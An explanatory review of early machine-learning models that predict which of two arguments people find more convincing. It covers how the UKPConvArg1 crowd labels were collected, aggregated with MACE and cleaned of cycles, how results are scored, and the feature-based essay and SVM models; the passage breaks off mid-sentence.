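# Predicting which arguments people find convincing: early machine-learning models and how far they judge as people do

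## What it means to predict which argument is convincing

Convincingness prediction is a task in computational argumentation, the branch of language technology that deals with arguments. A program receives two short arguments for the same side of a question and must predict which one people will judge more convincing. Convincingness here means how strongly an argument persuades its readers, whether or not it is sound or its claims are true.

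*Which argument is more convincing?* (Habernal and Gurevych, 2016) illustrates the task with two comments from a debate website, both in favour of compulsory physical education in schools. Argument 1 is that 112,000 people had died so far in 2011 from lack of physical activity and that people are becoming obese, and it ends in four exclamation marks. Argument 2 is that some children understand nothing except physical education, "especially rich children of rich parents". Four of the five people who compared them chose Argument 1, so a program gets this pair right if it does the same. Their reasons were that Argument 1 used statistics or talked about health, or that Argument 2 was harsh. The fifth person called the two equal because neither cited any evidence.

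Habernal and Gurevych asked people to choose the more convincing of two arguments (a pairwise judgement) because they thought a score for a single argument (a pointwise rating) would depend too much on the reader's beliefs. Both arguments took the same side of the issue, so readers could not simply choose the side they already agreed with.

### Convincing, sound, true, mind-changing

An argument can convince its readers, be sound, make true claims, or change a particular person's mind. It can usually have one of these properties without the others, but a sound argument has true premises by definition. People can easily assume that a more convincing argument is better, and then that it is correct.

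Soundness is the strictest of them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, a deductive argument is valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. "All toasters are made of gold; all golden things are time-travel devices; so all toasters are time-travel devices" is valid but unsound. An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, so finding a flaw in an argument for compulsory physical education does not settle whether schools should require it.

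Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017) point out in *Argumentation Quality Assessment* that few everyday arguments are sound in this sense. Theorists therefore usually ask for cogency, meaning premises that are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to support it. The study compared crowd verdicts with three experts' ratings of the same debate comments. Over 736 pairs, the crowd's choice correlated at 0.59 with the experts' ratings of cogency and at 0.64 with their ratings of overall quality. The crowd's choices thus reflected much of what experts mean by a good argument, but left considerable room for disagreement.

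Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) found a wider gap in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, which ranked 13 students and nine configurations of large language models on 192 political debates. Crowd workers who compared excerpts ranked all nine configurations above every student. The researchers also ranked the debaters by wins in a formal dialogue game, which a debater loses by conceding the opponent's opening claim or withdrawing their own. The student who came first in this ranking was fifteenth in the crowd's. The game is a poor measure of soundness, though, because the language models judged for themselves whether they had conceded, so their results may partly reflect a tendency not to concede.

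Truth applies to single claims rather than to whole arguments. The number in Argument 1 looks like a garbled version of an estimate given by the US public-health agency CDC, and published in 2005, of 111,909 excess deaths associated with obesity. That estimate concerns body weight, not exercise, and it was six years old in 2011. The claim as written is probably false, but at least one reader preferred the argument because it used statistics.

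"Convincing" can also mean changing someone's mind, but a reader can rate a message as very persuasive and keep the same opinion, as the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) notes. Researchers dispute how far ratings predict real effects. If the people who rate an anti-smoking advert highly are also the most likely to quit, that correlation across people doesn't show whether the higher-rated of two adverts makes more people quit. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* reports this objection, but also reports that ratings were a valid guide to a message's effect in recent randomised studies that followed people over time. In one of them, vaping-prevention adverts that viewers found more persuasive at the start led to lower susceptibility to vaping much later. The same may not be true of debate comments on atheism or school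 uniforms, which are quite different from adverts on one health topic.

The 2016 collection, UKPConvArg1, records which arguments third parties judged more convincing. Habernal and Gurevych told the workers to be objective, not to judge the truth of the proposition and not to express their own position. The workers therefore had to set aside some of what normally makes an argument convincing to them. The labels also don't show whether anyone changed their mind. For that, researchers turned to another 2016 collection, from the forum ChangeMyView, where the person who opened a discussion marks the replies that changed their view. *Persuasion Index* (2026), a framework for analysing persuasive text, draws on both collections.

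The word "convincing" can mislead, because some philosophers reserve it for arguments that would win over every reasonable being and call arguments that win over a particular audience "persuasive". Following that usage, Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017) objected in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* that the 2016 labels are subjective and so reflect rhetorical effectiveness, or success in persuading an audience. The objection is fair, and it matches the definition of convincingness given above.

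### How a program learns to predict a verdict

The program learns from examples rather than from hand-written rules about what convinces people. The researcher gives it many pairs of arguments, each with the answer treated as correct (the gold label), and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. These pairs are the training data. The researcher keeps other pairs back as test data, because a program can do well on its training data just by memorising it.

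A program needs numbers to calculate with, so the text has to become numbers first. One way is to measure features, which are properties such as length or the share of exclamation marks. Argument 1 has 30 words, four exclamation marks and two numerals; Argument 2 has 16 words and none of the other two. Take an invented model that adds 0.05 points for each extra word, subtracts 0.1 for each extra exclamation mark and adds 0.3 for each extra numeral. Argument 1 leads by

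0.05 × 14 − 0.1 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.7 − 0.4 + 0.6 = 0.9 points,

so the model picks Argument 1. Training consists of finding the weights, here 0.05, −0.1 and 0.3, that give the fewest or smallest errors on the training pairs. Most of the lead in this case comes from length, a property that none of the five readers mentioned.

The other common way is to replace each word with a word embedding, a list of numbers learned from a large body of text so that words used in similar ways, such as "obese" and "overweight", get similar lists. A model can then apply what it learns from arguments containing one of these words to arguments containing the other, which it could not do with plain word counts. Habernal and Gurevych's neural network started from embeddings that other researchers had trained on 840 billion words and word-like units of web text.

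How researchers split the data between training and testing matters a good deal. Thirty arguments on one topic make 435 pairs, and each argument appears in 29 of them. If those pairs were split at random, most arguments would appear in both the training and test data, and the model could learn which individual arguments tend to win. Cross-topic evaluation prevents this by testing the model on a topic left out of training. UKPConvArg1 has 32 topics, so Habernal and Gurevych trained on 31, tested on the remaining one, and repeated this until every topic had served as the test. Each topic is one side of a question, so the model tested on "physical education should be mandatory: yes" had trained on the "no" side, and its training data already contained much of the subject's vocabulary.

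### Scoring the predictions

Accuracy is the share of pairs on which the model and the gold label agree. A model that gets 78 of 100 pairs right has an accuracy of 0.78, which is the best result in the 2016 study. Because there are two possible answers and they are about equally frequent, guessing at random gives 0.50, so the useful range is from 0.50 to 1.

When a model orders a whole set of arguments, researchers compare its order with people's using rank correlation, which runs from 1 (same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (reverse order). Suppose people rank five arguments 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the model ranks the same five 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Spearman's coefficient uses the differences in rank, which are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1. Their squares add up to 4, so the coefficient is 1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × 24) = 0.8. Kendall's coefficient counts pairs. The model orders eight of the ten possible pairs as people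 do and two the other way, so the coefficient is (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6. Because the two coefficients are on different scales, a Spearman value from one study is not comparable with a Kendall value from another. Habernal and Gurevych's best model reached a Spearman coefficient of 0.40, the same as a model would get on five arguments if it put people's favourite fourth and otherwise kept their order.

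Raw agreement flatters judges who would often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two experts read 180 pairs of legal arguments and judged which argument in each pair was more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 pairs, or 56%. If each expert chose the first and second argument about equally often, they would agree on 50% by chance, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be 0.06 / 0.50, or roughly 0.1. The correction is larger when the answers are lopsided. Two people who each say "A" nine times in ten will agree on 82% of pairs by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so 85% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.17.

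### Four tests of judging as people do

All these scores compare verdicts, but a model could match people's verdicts while judging quite differently. A fuller comparison would also cover whether the model has difficulty with the same cases as people, relies on the same reasons, and ignores the same things.

If the same pairs are hard for a model and for people, the model should make more mistakes on pairs that divide people. Habernal and Gurevych looked at about fifty wrong predictions and found that the errors were unrelated to how the workers' votes had split. This is evidence, though from a small sample, that the 2016 models did not have difficulty with the same pairs as people. In a more recent study, *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a language model matched the majority verdict on 72% of pairs, while two people agreed with each other on only 56%. Part of this gap arises because a majority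 is easier to match than a single person; on average, 65% of the people who judged a pair were in its majority. *STATe-of-Thoughts* also sorted pairs by how far apart the model had scored the two arguments. People agreed with each other 58% of the time both on the pairs scored closest together and on those scored furthest apart. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only about fifty pairs, so this is at most a hint that the pairs that are close for the model differ from those that are close for people.

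The reasons behind a verdict are harder to study than the verdict itself, because a verdict does not show what produced it. In the study of legal arguments, language models acting as judges consistently found GPT-4o's arguments the least persuasive, but neither human expert rated them lowest. This suggests that the models responded to something the experts did not care about. The evidence is indirect, and the two experts barely agreed with each other, so their ratings are a weak standard for comparison.

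Altering an argument is a more direct way to check what a judge ignores. *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (2025) paired an emotional argument with an unemotional one, toned down the emotional one, and checked whether it then did better, worse or the same against its unchanged rival. The same method works for length, spelling or the order of the arguments. People need to judge the altered versions too, because they may well respond to features that they ought to ignore. A model that also responds to those features is then judging as people do.

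A model can predict which arguments people choose without using the reasons behind their choices. Suppose people compare 100 pairs of arguments about school uniforms and always choose the one that offers more evidence. Evidence takes space, so in 80 of the pairs that argument is also the longer one. A program that always picks the longer argument is then 80% accurate, even though it can't recognise evidence. It gets the other 20 pairs wrong, though people may find them easy. If someone pads a weak argument with empty sentences until it is the longer of the two, the program switches to it, while readers still choose the other. In a new collection where the argument with more evidence is longer in only half the pairs, the program's accuracy drops to 50%.

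A second program might look for evidence, but clumsily, and get 75 pairs right. It would be less accurate than the program that measures length, but it would come much closer to judging as people do, and its accuracy would probably drop less on the new collection.

### From essay scoring to language-model judges

The work grew out of automated essay scoring. Persing and Ng scored the organisation of student essays in 2010 and the strength of their arguments in 2015, as *Let's discuss! Quality Dimensions and Annotated Datasets for Computational Argument Quality Assessment* (Ivanova, Huber and Niklaus, 2024) recounts. UKPConvArg1 and the ChangeMyView data followed in 2016 and shifted attention to online debate. In 2017 Wachsmuth and colleagues sorted the many notions of argument quality into a common scheme. A year later, *Finding Convincing Arguments Using Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning*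 (Simpson and Gurevych, 2018) applied a new statistical method to the 2016 crowd data. In 2019 and 2020 IBM researchers built collections of arguments commissioned from crowd workers, and asked whether a reader would recommend an argument for use in a speech. From about 2023 researchers began asking large language models to judge arguments directly, with instructions and without training on labelled pairs. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) tested 12 openly available models on crowd-judged pairs, asking separately about logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality. The best model agreed with the crowd at a kappa of 0.493.

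## How crowd judgements became a gold standard

No objective answer exists for which of two arguments is more convincing, so Habernal and Gurevych built a gold standard from crowd votes. The meaning of a score such as 0.78 depends on how they combined the votes and which pairs of arguments they discarded.

### Collecting the votes

The arguments came from two debate sites, createdebate.com and procon.org, which already sorted comments by question and side and whose licences allowed republication. Habernal and Gurevych looked for debates with at least 25 comments of 10 to 110 words that answered the question directly instead of replying to another comment. The upper limit excluded a long tail of lengthy comments (the median comment had 36 words, but the mean was 66). They removed silly debates such as "Superman vs. Batman" by hand, which left 16 debates. Each side of a debate counted as a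 topic, so there were 32 topics. They drew 25 to 35 arguments at random from each topic and paired every argument with every other in the same topic. This gave 1,052 arguments and 16,927 pairs, or about 529 pairs per topic.

Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, judged each pair. They said whether the first argument was more convincing, the second was, or the two were equal, and they had to give a reason of 30 to 140 characters. About 3,900 workers took part, all of whom had to be in the United States and have an acceptance rate of at least 96% on earlier jobs. The work cost $5,520, including pilot studies, or roughly 6.5 cents per judgement. Workers could also state their own view of the topic. Two thirds had none, 20% agreed with the side that the arguments defended, and 14% disagreed.

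Habernal and Gurevych then checked the written reasons by hand and rejected 1,161 judgements, a little over 1% of the total. They rejected all the work of people who pasted the same reason repeatedly, copied from the arguments, wrote nonsense or argued for their own opinion. Arguing for one's own opinion is different from cheating, because someone who does it has presumably read the arguments. Excluding these people skews the collection towards detached readers.

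### Estimating one answer from five votes

Habernal and Gurevych combined the five votes using MACE, a method that Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*. Taking the majority is the simplest method, but it gives a careless worker as much say as a careful one. MACE addresses a circular problem. The votes of reliable workers could be used to find the right answers, but identifying those workers seems to require knowing the right answers first.

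MACE estimates the true answers and each worker's reliability together. It assumes that each item has one true answer and that, for each item, a worker either knows that answer and gives it or "spams", meaning the worker answers out of habit without regard to the item. The program starts with random guesses about how often each worker spams. It uses these to calculate the most likely answers, uses those answers to revise its estimate of each worker, and repeats the cycle. Hovy and colleagues ran 50 rounds from each of 100 random starting points and kept the result that made the observed votes most probable.

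Suppose a worker who knows the answer 80% of the time votes for Argument 1, and three workers who know it only 20% of the time vote for Argument 2. When they don't know the answer, all four spam, picking each of the three possible answers equally often. The reliable worker gives the true answer with probability 0.8 + 0.2/3 = 0.87 and a particular wrong answer with probability 0.07, so this vote favours Argument 1 by 13 to 1. Each of the other votes favours Argument 2 by 0.47 to 0.27, or 1.75 to 1, and the three together favour it by about 5.4 to 1. MACE would therefore output Argument 1, with a probability of about 0.67, whereas a majority vote would give Argument 2.

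The method works well on questions that have a right answer. On 800 items about whether one sentence follows from another, MACE matched the experts' labels 93% of the time, compared with 90% for majority voting. MACE's estimates of the workers' reliability correlated at 0.91 with their real accuracy.

MACE suits judgements of convincingness less well. If a careful reader honestly prefers the argument it doesn't select, MACE treats that vote as spam and gives the reader's votes on every other pair less weight. Hovy and colleagues acknowledge that workers who try can be wrong, but defend assuming they are always right as a simplification. They also chose not to model how difficult each item is, so a dissenting vote counts against a worker as much on a close pair as on an obvious one. A MACE competence score for this task therefore reflects both diligence and agreement with other workers. *Balancing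 Quality and Variation* (2025) reports that spam filters can distort the distribution of labels. MACE gives some workers less weight instead of removing them, but I expect this to have a similar effect.

The estimates are also based on few votes for many workers. The 3,900 people made an average of about 22 judgements, but they did not share the work evenly. *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds* (2019) uses a sample with one vote per pair, and only 1,442 of the workers appear in it. Many of the others probably judged only a handful of pairs, which is too few to tell a careless reader from one with unusual taste.

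MACE also gives the uncertainty of each answer as an entropy, which is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when all answers are equally likely. Habernal and Gurevych set the program's threshold to 0.95, which keeps the 95% of pairs with the lowest entropy. This first filter removed 846 pairs, or 5%, and would have removed the same number however well the workers agreed. *Ranking Passages for Argument Convincingness* (Potash, Ferguson and Hazen, 2019) describes a larger collection built for the Bing search engine. It instead required a confidence of 0.95 in each label, which removed 43% of the training pairs. The 2016 filter was mild by comparison, though the 2019 workers had no "equal" option, which probably made more of their labels uncertain.

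### Removing contradictions

Even when every pair of arguments has a label, the labels may not produce a ranking. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, no ranked list can agree with all three labels. To find such cycles, Habernal and Gurevych built an argument graph for each topic, with a dot for each argument and an arrow from the more convincing argument in each pair to the less convincing one. The arguments can be ranked without contradiction only if no path along the arrows leads back to its starting point.

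They first gave each pair a weight:

weight = σ(S − 10 × D), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

S is the summed MACE competence of the workers who gave the gold answer, and D is the summed competence of those who gave any other answer, including "equal". The sigmoid function σ converts S − 10D to a weight between 0 and 1. Five agreeing workers, each with a competence of 0.8, give σ(4) = 0.98. Four such workers and one dissenter with a competence of 0.6 give σ(3.2 − 6) = σ(−2.8), or about 0.06. If the dissenter's competence is only 0.2, the weight is σ(1.2) = 0.77. Habernal and Gurevych chose the factor of 10 to penalize dissent strictly, so the weight depends mostly on whether anyone with a decent competence score disagreed.

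The weight determines only the order in which pairs are added to the graph. The procedure adds pairs one at a time, starting with the highest weight, and skips any pair that would close a cycle. If "A beats B" has a weight of 0.98, "B beats C" 0.90 and "C beats A" 0.06, the procedure adds the first two and skips the third. It would keep a pair with a weight of 0.06 that didn't close a cycle.

Habernal and Gurevych tested whether the order of the pairs mattered. With the best pairs first, the procedure skipped 35 pairs per topic on average, and the first cycle appeared after 199 pairs. In random order, it skipped 42 on average, and the first cycle appeared after 84. With the worst pairs first, it skipped 60 on average, and the first cycle appeared after 37. Disputed labels therefore cause a good share of the contradictions.

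They also dropped all ties before building the final graph, which was the largest loss of all.

| Stage | Pairs removed | Pairs left |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | – | 16,927 |
| Least certain 5%, according to MACE | 846 | 16,081 |
| Ties | 3,289 | 12,792 |
| Pairs that would close a cycle | 1,142 | 11,650 |

Habernal and Gurevych (2020) released the 16,081 pairs and the 11,650 pairs as separate versions in *UKP Convincing Arguments v1*, along with a list of the 1,052 arguments and their scores. The smaller set, UKPConvArgStrict, contains 69% of the pairs that the workers judged. The 2016 models reached accuracies of 0.76 and 0.78 on this set.

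### Does convincingness form a consistent order?

Habernal and Gurevych concluded that, if ties are not allowed, convincingness has the properties of a strict total order, in which every argument has its own place. Part of their evidence was a transitivity score, which applies to two arguments linked both by a direct comparison and by a longer chain of comparisons. The score is the number of comparisons in the longest chain. If A beats B, B beats C, C beats Z, and A also beats Z directly, the score is 3. Long chains that agree with a direct comparison are a sign of consistency, and the score averaged 10.8 in the final graphs of these comparisons.

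This number is weak evidence, because the procedure had already removed every pair that would have contradicted a chain. A perfect ranking of 33 arguments with all its pairs present would average 12, and any densely connected graph without cycles will come fairly close. The score was even slightly higher, at 11.3, when the worst pairs were added first.

Most of the pairs that people could tell apart fit a common order. The procedure skipped pairs that would have closed a cycle, and these were only 1,142 of the 12,792 untied pairs, or 9%. If the labels had been random, it would have skipped far more, because each new pair would have had an even chance of contradicting any chain that already joined its two arguments.

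The ties fit it much less well. When Habernal and Gurevych kept them and merged equal arguments into one dot, the procedure skipped 132 pairs per topic instead of 35, and the 33 arguments collapsed into 16 groups. They took this to mean that people find it harder to judge equality consistently. But small differences between arguments could produce the same result. If A is slightly better than B, and B slightly better than C, a reader may call each of those pairs equal and still see that A is better than C. Those three answers contradict each other only if "equal" means exactly equal.

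A cycle can also arise without anyone making a mistake. Suppose one reader ranks three arguments A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B. Each reader is consistent, yet two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Because different workers judged different pairs, the 2016 data can contain cycles of this kind as well as cycles caused by carelessness, and the cleaning procedure removes both.

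Treating comparisons as a matter of chance avoids the need to discard any data. Gienapp, Stein and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Pairwise Annotation of Argument Quality*, used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each argument a strength that determines its chance of winning. If A has a strength of 3 and B of 1, A wins with probability 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. Some cycles are then normal. For example, three equally strong arguments form one a quarter of the time. The researchers fitted a version of this model to 20 of the UKPConvArg1 topics, with 32 arguments each. A ranking from one vote per pair correlated at 0.95 with the ranking from all five votes. The correlation is high partly because the single votes were also part of the full set, and because each argument appears in 31 pairs, so odd votes average out. The result still suggests that the broad ranking of arguments within a topic is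 stable, although many single verdicts are not.

### What the cleaning does to a model's score

The discarded third consisted of the uncertain, tied and contradictory pairs, so UKPConvArgStrict is easier than the full set of pairs that people judged. As a rough estimate of the effect, a model that gets 78% of the 11,650 strict pairs and half of the 1,142 cycle-making pairs right would have an accuracy of 75.5% on the untied pairs. If the 3,289 ties also count, and the model can only name a winner, its accuracy drops to 60%.

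The cleaning particularly helps programs that give every argument a single score. Such a program can never produce a cycle, so it gets at least one pair wrong in every cycle in the data, and the cleaning removed all the cycles. *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019) later found that pairwise judgements agreed with separate ratings of single arguments when those ratings were far apart, but noted that existing methods still did not deal with pairs of similar quality.

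Habernal and Gurevych could reply that the lost pairs were mostly noise, and Potash and colleagues offer some support. When they removed every set of passages that contained a cycle, their model's ranking improved from a Kendall coefficient of 0.419 to 0.464, even though this removed 61% of the training pairs. Removing low-confidence pairs instead raised the coefficient only to 0.436. But they had also removed every set with a cycle from the test data, so the experiment shows that clean training data help with clean test data, not how well the model would do on pairs that people find hard. For UKPConvArg1 itself, *Finding Convincing Arguments Using Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning* reports results from training on uncleaned votes, but it too tests on the cleaned labels.

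### From pairs to a score for each argument

To rank all the arguments on a topic, Habernal and Gurevych scored each one with PageRank, the method Google's founders devised for ranking web pages. An argument's PageRank is the share of time a person would spend on it if they moved through the argument graph by following arrows at random and occasionally jumping to a random argument. Since the arrows point from winners to losers, this person would drift towards the losers, so a high score means an unconvincing argument.

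If argument A beats B and C, B beats C, and the wanderer follows an arrow 85% of the time (the usual setting), the scores are about 0.20 for A, 0.28 for B and 0.52 for C. These scores rank the arguments correctly, with the most convincing lowest, but B's score is much closer to A's than to C's, even though A has two wins, B one and C none. The models learned to predict the scores themselves, so a model trained on scores like these would mostly learn to separate bad arguments from very bad ones.

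Potash and colleagues instead scored each argument by its win rate, the share of comparisons it wins. In their collection, models trained to predict win rates ranked passages better than models trained to predict PageRank scores, whichever way the researchers filtered the training data. With no filtering, the Kendall coefficients were 0.442 for win rate and 0.408 for PageRank.

PageRank also handles cycles badly, since the wanderer can get stuck in one. *Finding Convincing Arguments Using Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning* reports a small artificial test in which three arguments beat each other in a circle and a fourth beat a fifth. PageRank placed the fourth below all three in the circle, although it had won its only comparison. Gienapp and colleagues write that Habernal and Gurevych avoided this problem by running PageRank on the graph without cycles. But the 2016 paper describes a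 graph that includes ties as two-way links, and the wanderer can go back and forth along those. The gold ranking therefore depends on the ranking method as well as the votes, and a low rank correlation may partly reflect flaws in the gold ranking itself.

### The human ceiling

Habernal and Gurevych did not report Cohen's kappa or a similar agreement measure, because other researchers had disputed whether such measures suit crowdsourced data. They cite Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), who argue in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* that agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good set of annotations, and that a statistical model of the annotators is more informative. Hovy and colleagues add that anyone can raise agreement by removing annotators who disagree, and that it becomes perfect when only one is left. These are sound reasons not to treat agreement as proof of quality,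 but agreement also measures how much readers differ, which matters in a study of what people find convincing.

In its place, Habernal and Gurevych offered an estimate of human performance, an accuracy of 0.935, which is well above their models' 0.76 and 0.78. For each pair, they took the worker whom MACE ranked highest among those who had judged it, and checked that worker's answer against the gold label. The figure comes from the pilot study, not the final collection. Gienapp and colleagues later repeated it as an indication that crowds can judge pairs reliably.

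The comparison is partly circular. The worker's own vote helped to set the label, and it usually had the most influence because MACE rated this worker the most reliable. MACE had also ranked workers higher for giving the answers it estimated to be correct. Habernal and Gurevych regard the chosen workers' average overall rank of 11 as decent rather than exceptional, but they do not give the number of workers in the pilot, so it is hard to know how selective that rank is.

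A person's own vote can greatly increase how often they agree with the gold label. For example, if 70% of all readers would choose Argument 1 over Argument 2, with no ties, and the label is the majority vote of a panel of five, a random reader outside the panel would match the label 63% of the time. A panel member would match it 75% of the time. A program that always picks the argument most readers prefer would match it 84% of the time, because the panel's majority will sometimes choose Argument 2.

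Researchers therefore have two figures to estimate. A fair measure of human performance would compare ordinary workers' choices with other people's labels, on the same pairs that the models face. A true ceiling would be the accuracy of a program that always gave the majority view of all readers, and it could be well above the human figure. Estimating both requires the individual votes. Habernal and Gurevych released theirs, but Romberg, Maurer and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment*, found individual judgements for only 24 of 103 collections.

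The published totals allow a rough estimate of how often workers matched the gold labels. For the 11,650 strict pairs, Habernal and Gurevych count 44,121 reasons from workers whose answer matched the gold label, or 3.8 of every five votes (76%). The workers had an advantage over the models because their own votes helped to set the labels, but they could also answer "equal", which is never correct in the strict version, while the models had to name a winner. With those caveats, an average worker matched the gold labels about as often as the 2016 models did, and much of the apparent gap between models and people comes from comparing the models with the most trusted worker on each pair.

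## Models built on hand-made text features

The first programs to predict convincingness used features that researchers chose by hand, such as spelling mistakes or the number of claims. Researchers can often see what these models' predictions depended on, which is harder to do with later models.

### Scoring student essays

In *Modeling Argument Strength in Student Essays*, Persing and Ng (2015) predicted the strength of the argument in 1,000 essays by university students learning English. Six readers, chosen from more than 30 applicants for how consistently they applied the scale, rated the essays from 1 to 4 in half-point steps. A 4 meant a strong argument that "would convince most readers". The scale is therefore close to a measure of convincingness, although the readers rated each essay on its own instead of comparing two.

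Persing and Ng left individual words out of the main feature set. A program that learns from words in essays about prisons mostly learns words about prisons, which are no help with an essay about *Animal Farm*. They used seven other types of feature, on top of a few simple rules that labelled sentences as claims, support or opposition:

- sequences of one to five parts of speech, which can pick up phrases such as "for example" without recording the words
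- who does what in a sentence, for instance whether "I" is the one making a statement, because essays that dwelt on the writer's own opinions tended to score lower
- 149 linking phrases, such as "in short", sorted into 14 lists by purpose
- how often sentences mention the same people or things
- how far the writer agrees with the statement set as the essay topic
- counts of main claims, lesser claims and premises
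- warning signs of a weak essay, such as having 15 sentences or fewer

Some of these features were predictions made by other programs. The program that identified claims and premises, for example, was trained on only 90 essays from a different collection. The final model multiplied each feature by a learned weight and added the results.

The main error measure was the average distance between the predicted score and the gold score. For example, if two essays have gold scores of 3.0 and 2.0 and the model predicts 2.8 and 2.6, it is off by 0.2 and 0.6, so its mean error is 0.4. The actual model's mean error was also about 0.4.

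| Method | Wrong score | Mean error | Correlation with gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the commonest score | 66.8% | 0.428 | 0 |
| Simple sentence rules only | 65.2% | 0.418 | 0.061 |
| Persing and Ng's model | 61.8% | 0.392 | 0.212 |

The model reduced the mean error by only 8% compared with giving every essay the same score. Its predictions also stayed close to the middle of the scale. In the version tuned for mean error, the median prediction was only 0.2 points higher for essays with a gold score of 3.5 (2.89) than for those with a gold score of 2.0 (2.69).

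The readers did not agree much either. Two readers gave an essay exactly the same score only 26% of the time, and the published percentages imply that their scores differed by at least 0.59 points on average. The model matched the gold score exactly on 38% of essays, but this does not show that it judged better than a human reader, because the gold scores were easier to match. The gold score for a disputed essay was the average of two ratings, rounded down to the nearest half point, and averaging pulls scores toward the middle. The gold score was 2.5 or 3.0 for 71% of the essays, and a method that always gave the most common score was right 33% of the time, more often than one reader matched another.

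Persing and Ng removed the feature types one at a time to see which mattered. Part-of-speech sequences, agreement with the topic statement, and the counts of claims and premises were generally the most useful, but the ranking depended on the measure. The features for who does what were the most important for predicting the exact score and among the least important on the other measures.

### The 2016 support vector machine

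A year later Habernal and Gurevych used far more features on UKPConvArg1. Their list includes:

- which words and word pairs occur
- sequences of parts of speech, and the grammatical rules needed to build each sentence
- seven readability formulas
- five sentiment scores, from very negative to very positive
- words missing from a standard spelling list
- the shares of exclamation marks, quotation marks, modal verbs such as "should", and superlatives
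- the balance of past and future tense
- the number of names of various kinds
- sentence length and the number of long words

This came to about 32,000 features per argument and 64,000 per pair. The great majority must be words, word pairs and grammar patterns, since the other items on the list add up to a few dozen numbers at most. Each of these words, pairs and patterns is absent from most comments.

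Many of these features are cruder than their names suggest. One of the readability formulas, the Automated Readability Index, estimates the American school grade needed to understand a text:

grade = 4.71 × (characters per word) + 0.5 × (words per sentence) − 21.43.

The comment about 112,000 deaths from lack of exercise, which spells "because" as "cuhz", has 30 words averaging 4.7 characters each. It has no sentence-ending punctuation until the final exclamation marks, so it counts as one sentence. Its readability grade is 22.1 + 15 − 21.4 = 15.7, which is university level. A full stop in the middle would halve the average sentence length and lower the grade to 8.2. A model can still learn from such grades, though it may be learning about punctuation.

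The classifier was a support vector machine (SVM), which represents each pair of arguments as a point in a space with one dimension per feature. Training fits a boundary between the pairs that the first argument won and those that the second won. The method favors a boundary with a wide gap on both sides, even if some training pairs fall on the wrong side.

The version that Habernal and Gurevych used allows the boundary to curve. In effect, it compares a new pair with the training pairs that determine the boundary (the support vectors), and each of these votes for its own label. The more similar a support vector is to the new pair, the more its vote counts:

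similarity = e^(−γ × d²),

where d is the distance between the two pairs' lists of features and γ sets how quickly influence fades with distance. Suppose only three support vectors are close enough to matter and all have the same learned weight. The first argument won in two of them, which have similarities of 0.8 and 0.5 to the new pair, and the second argument won in the other, with a similarity of 0.3. Leaving aside a constant that training adds, the total is 0.8 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 1.0. Since this is above zero, the SVM picks the first argument.

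The SVM's input is the first argument's features followed by the second's. Swapping the arguments changes this input, and the SVM's prediction is not guaranteed to reverse. Its predictions can also be circular, with A more convincing than B, B more convincing than C, and C more convincing than A. Because the order within each pair was random, the SVM probably learned from examples to treat the two positions much alike.

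In cross-topic evaluation on the cleaned pairs, the full SVM reached an accuracy of 0.78, while an SVM that used only the words and short word sequences in each argument reached 0.65. This gap would be expected if words such as "bottle" help little in a debate about school uniforms, and it suggests that most of the full SVM's 13-point advantage came from properties that carry over between topics. Those properties may have little to do with reasoning, since a rule that always picks the longer argument does almost as well as the full SVM.

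The SVM's accuracy averaged 78% but varied widely by topic. It got 90% of pairs right among arguments for banning plastic water bottles, but only 66% among arguments for evolution. For creation, the other side of the same debate, it got 84%. The subject therefore can't explain the gap, and neither can unfamiliar vocabulary, since the model trained on each side before being tested on the other. With about 33 arguments per topic, a few odd ones can change the accuracy a lot, because each appears in dozens of pairs.

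Habernal and Gurevych also read about fifty of the wrong predictions by the SVM and by their neural network, a BiLSTM that scored 0.76. The SVM was better at predicting that people dislike comments written entirely in capitals, while the BiLSTM did better on a few jokes and off-topic comments. Both had trouble with very negative language, which sometimes marked the weaker argument and sometimes the stronger one. A sentiment score measures how negative a comment is but not whether the anger is justified, so it can't separate the two cases. Habernal and Gurevych found no other pattern in the errors.

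For the ranking task, an SVM used the same features to predict each argument's PageRank score. The rank correlation with the gold scores was 0.40. Habernal and Gurevych calculated it on all 1,052 arguments together, not topic by topic, which can make a considerable difference. For example, two topics might have three arguments each, with gold ranks 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 6. A model that ranks them 4, 5, 6 and 1, 2, 3 orders each topic perfectly and would score 1 on both. But when the topics are pooled, every argument is three places off, and Spearman's coefficient is 1 − (6 × 54) / (6 × 35) = −0.54. Real cases are much less extreme, but PageRank scores within a topic add up to 1, so arguments in a topic of 25 have higher scores on average than those in a topic of 35. This difference is unrelated to how convincing the arguments are, but it can affect the pooled correlation.

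### Five features instead of 64,000

Chalaguine and Schulz (2017), in *Assessing Convincingness of Arguments in Online Debates with Limited Number of Features*, came close to the SVM's result with five features. They thought that a comment's convincingness depends on the standard of the debate around it, so they measured most features relative to the whole debate. For length, they used

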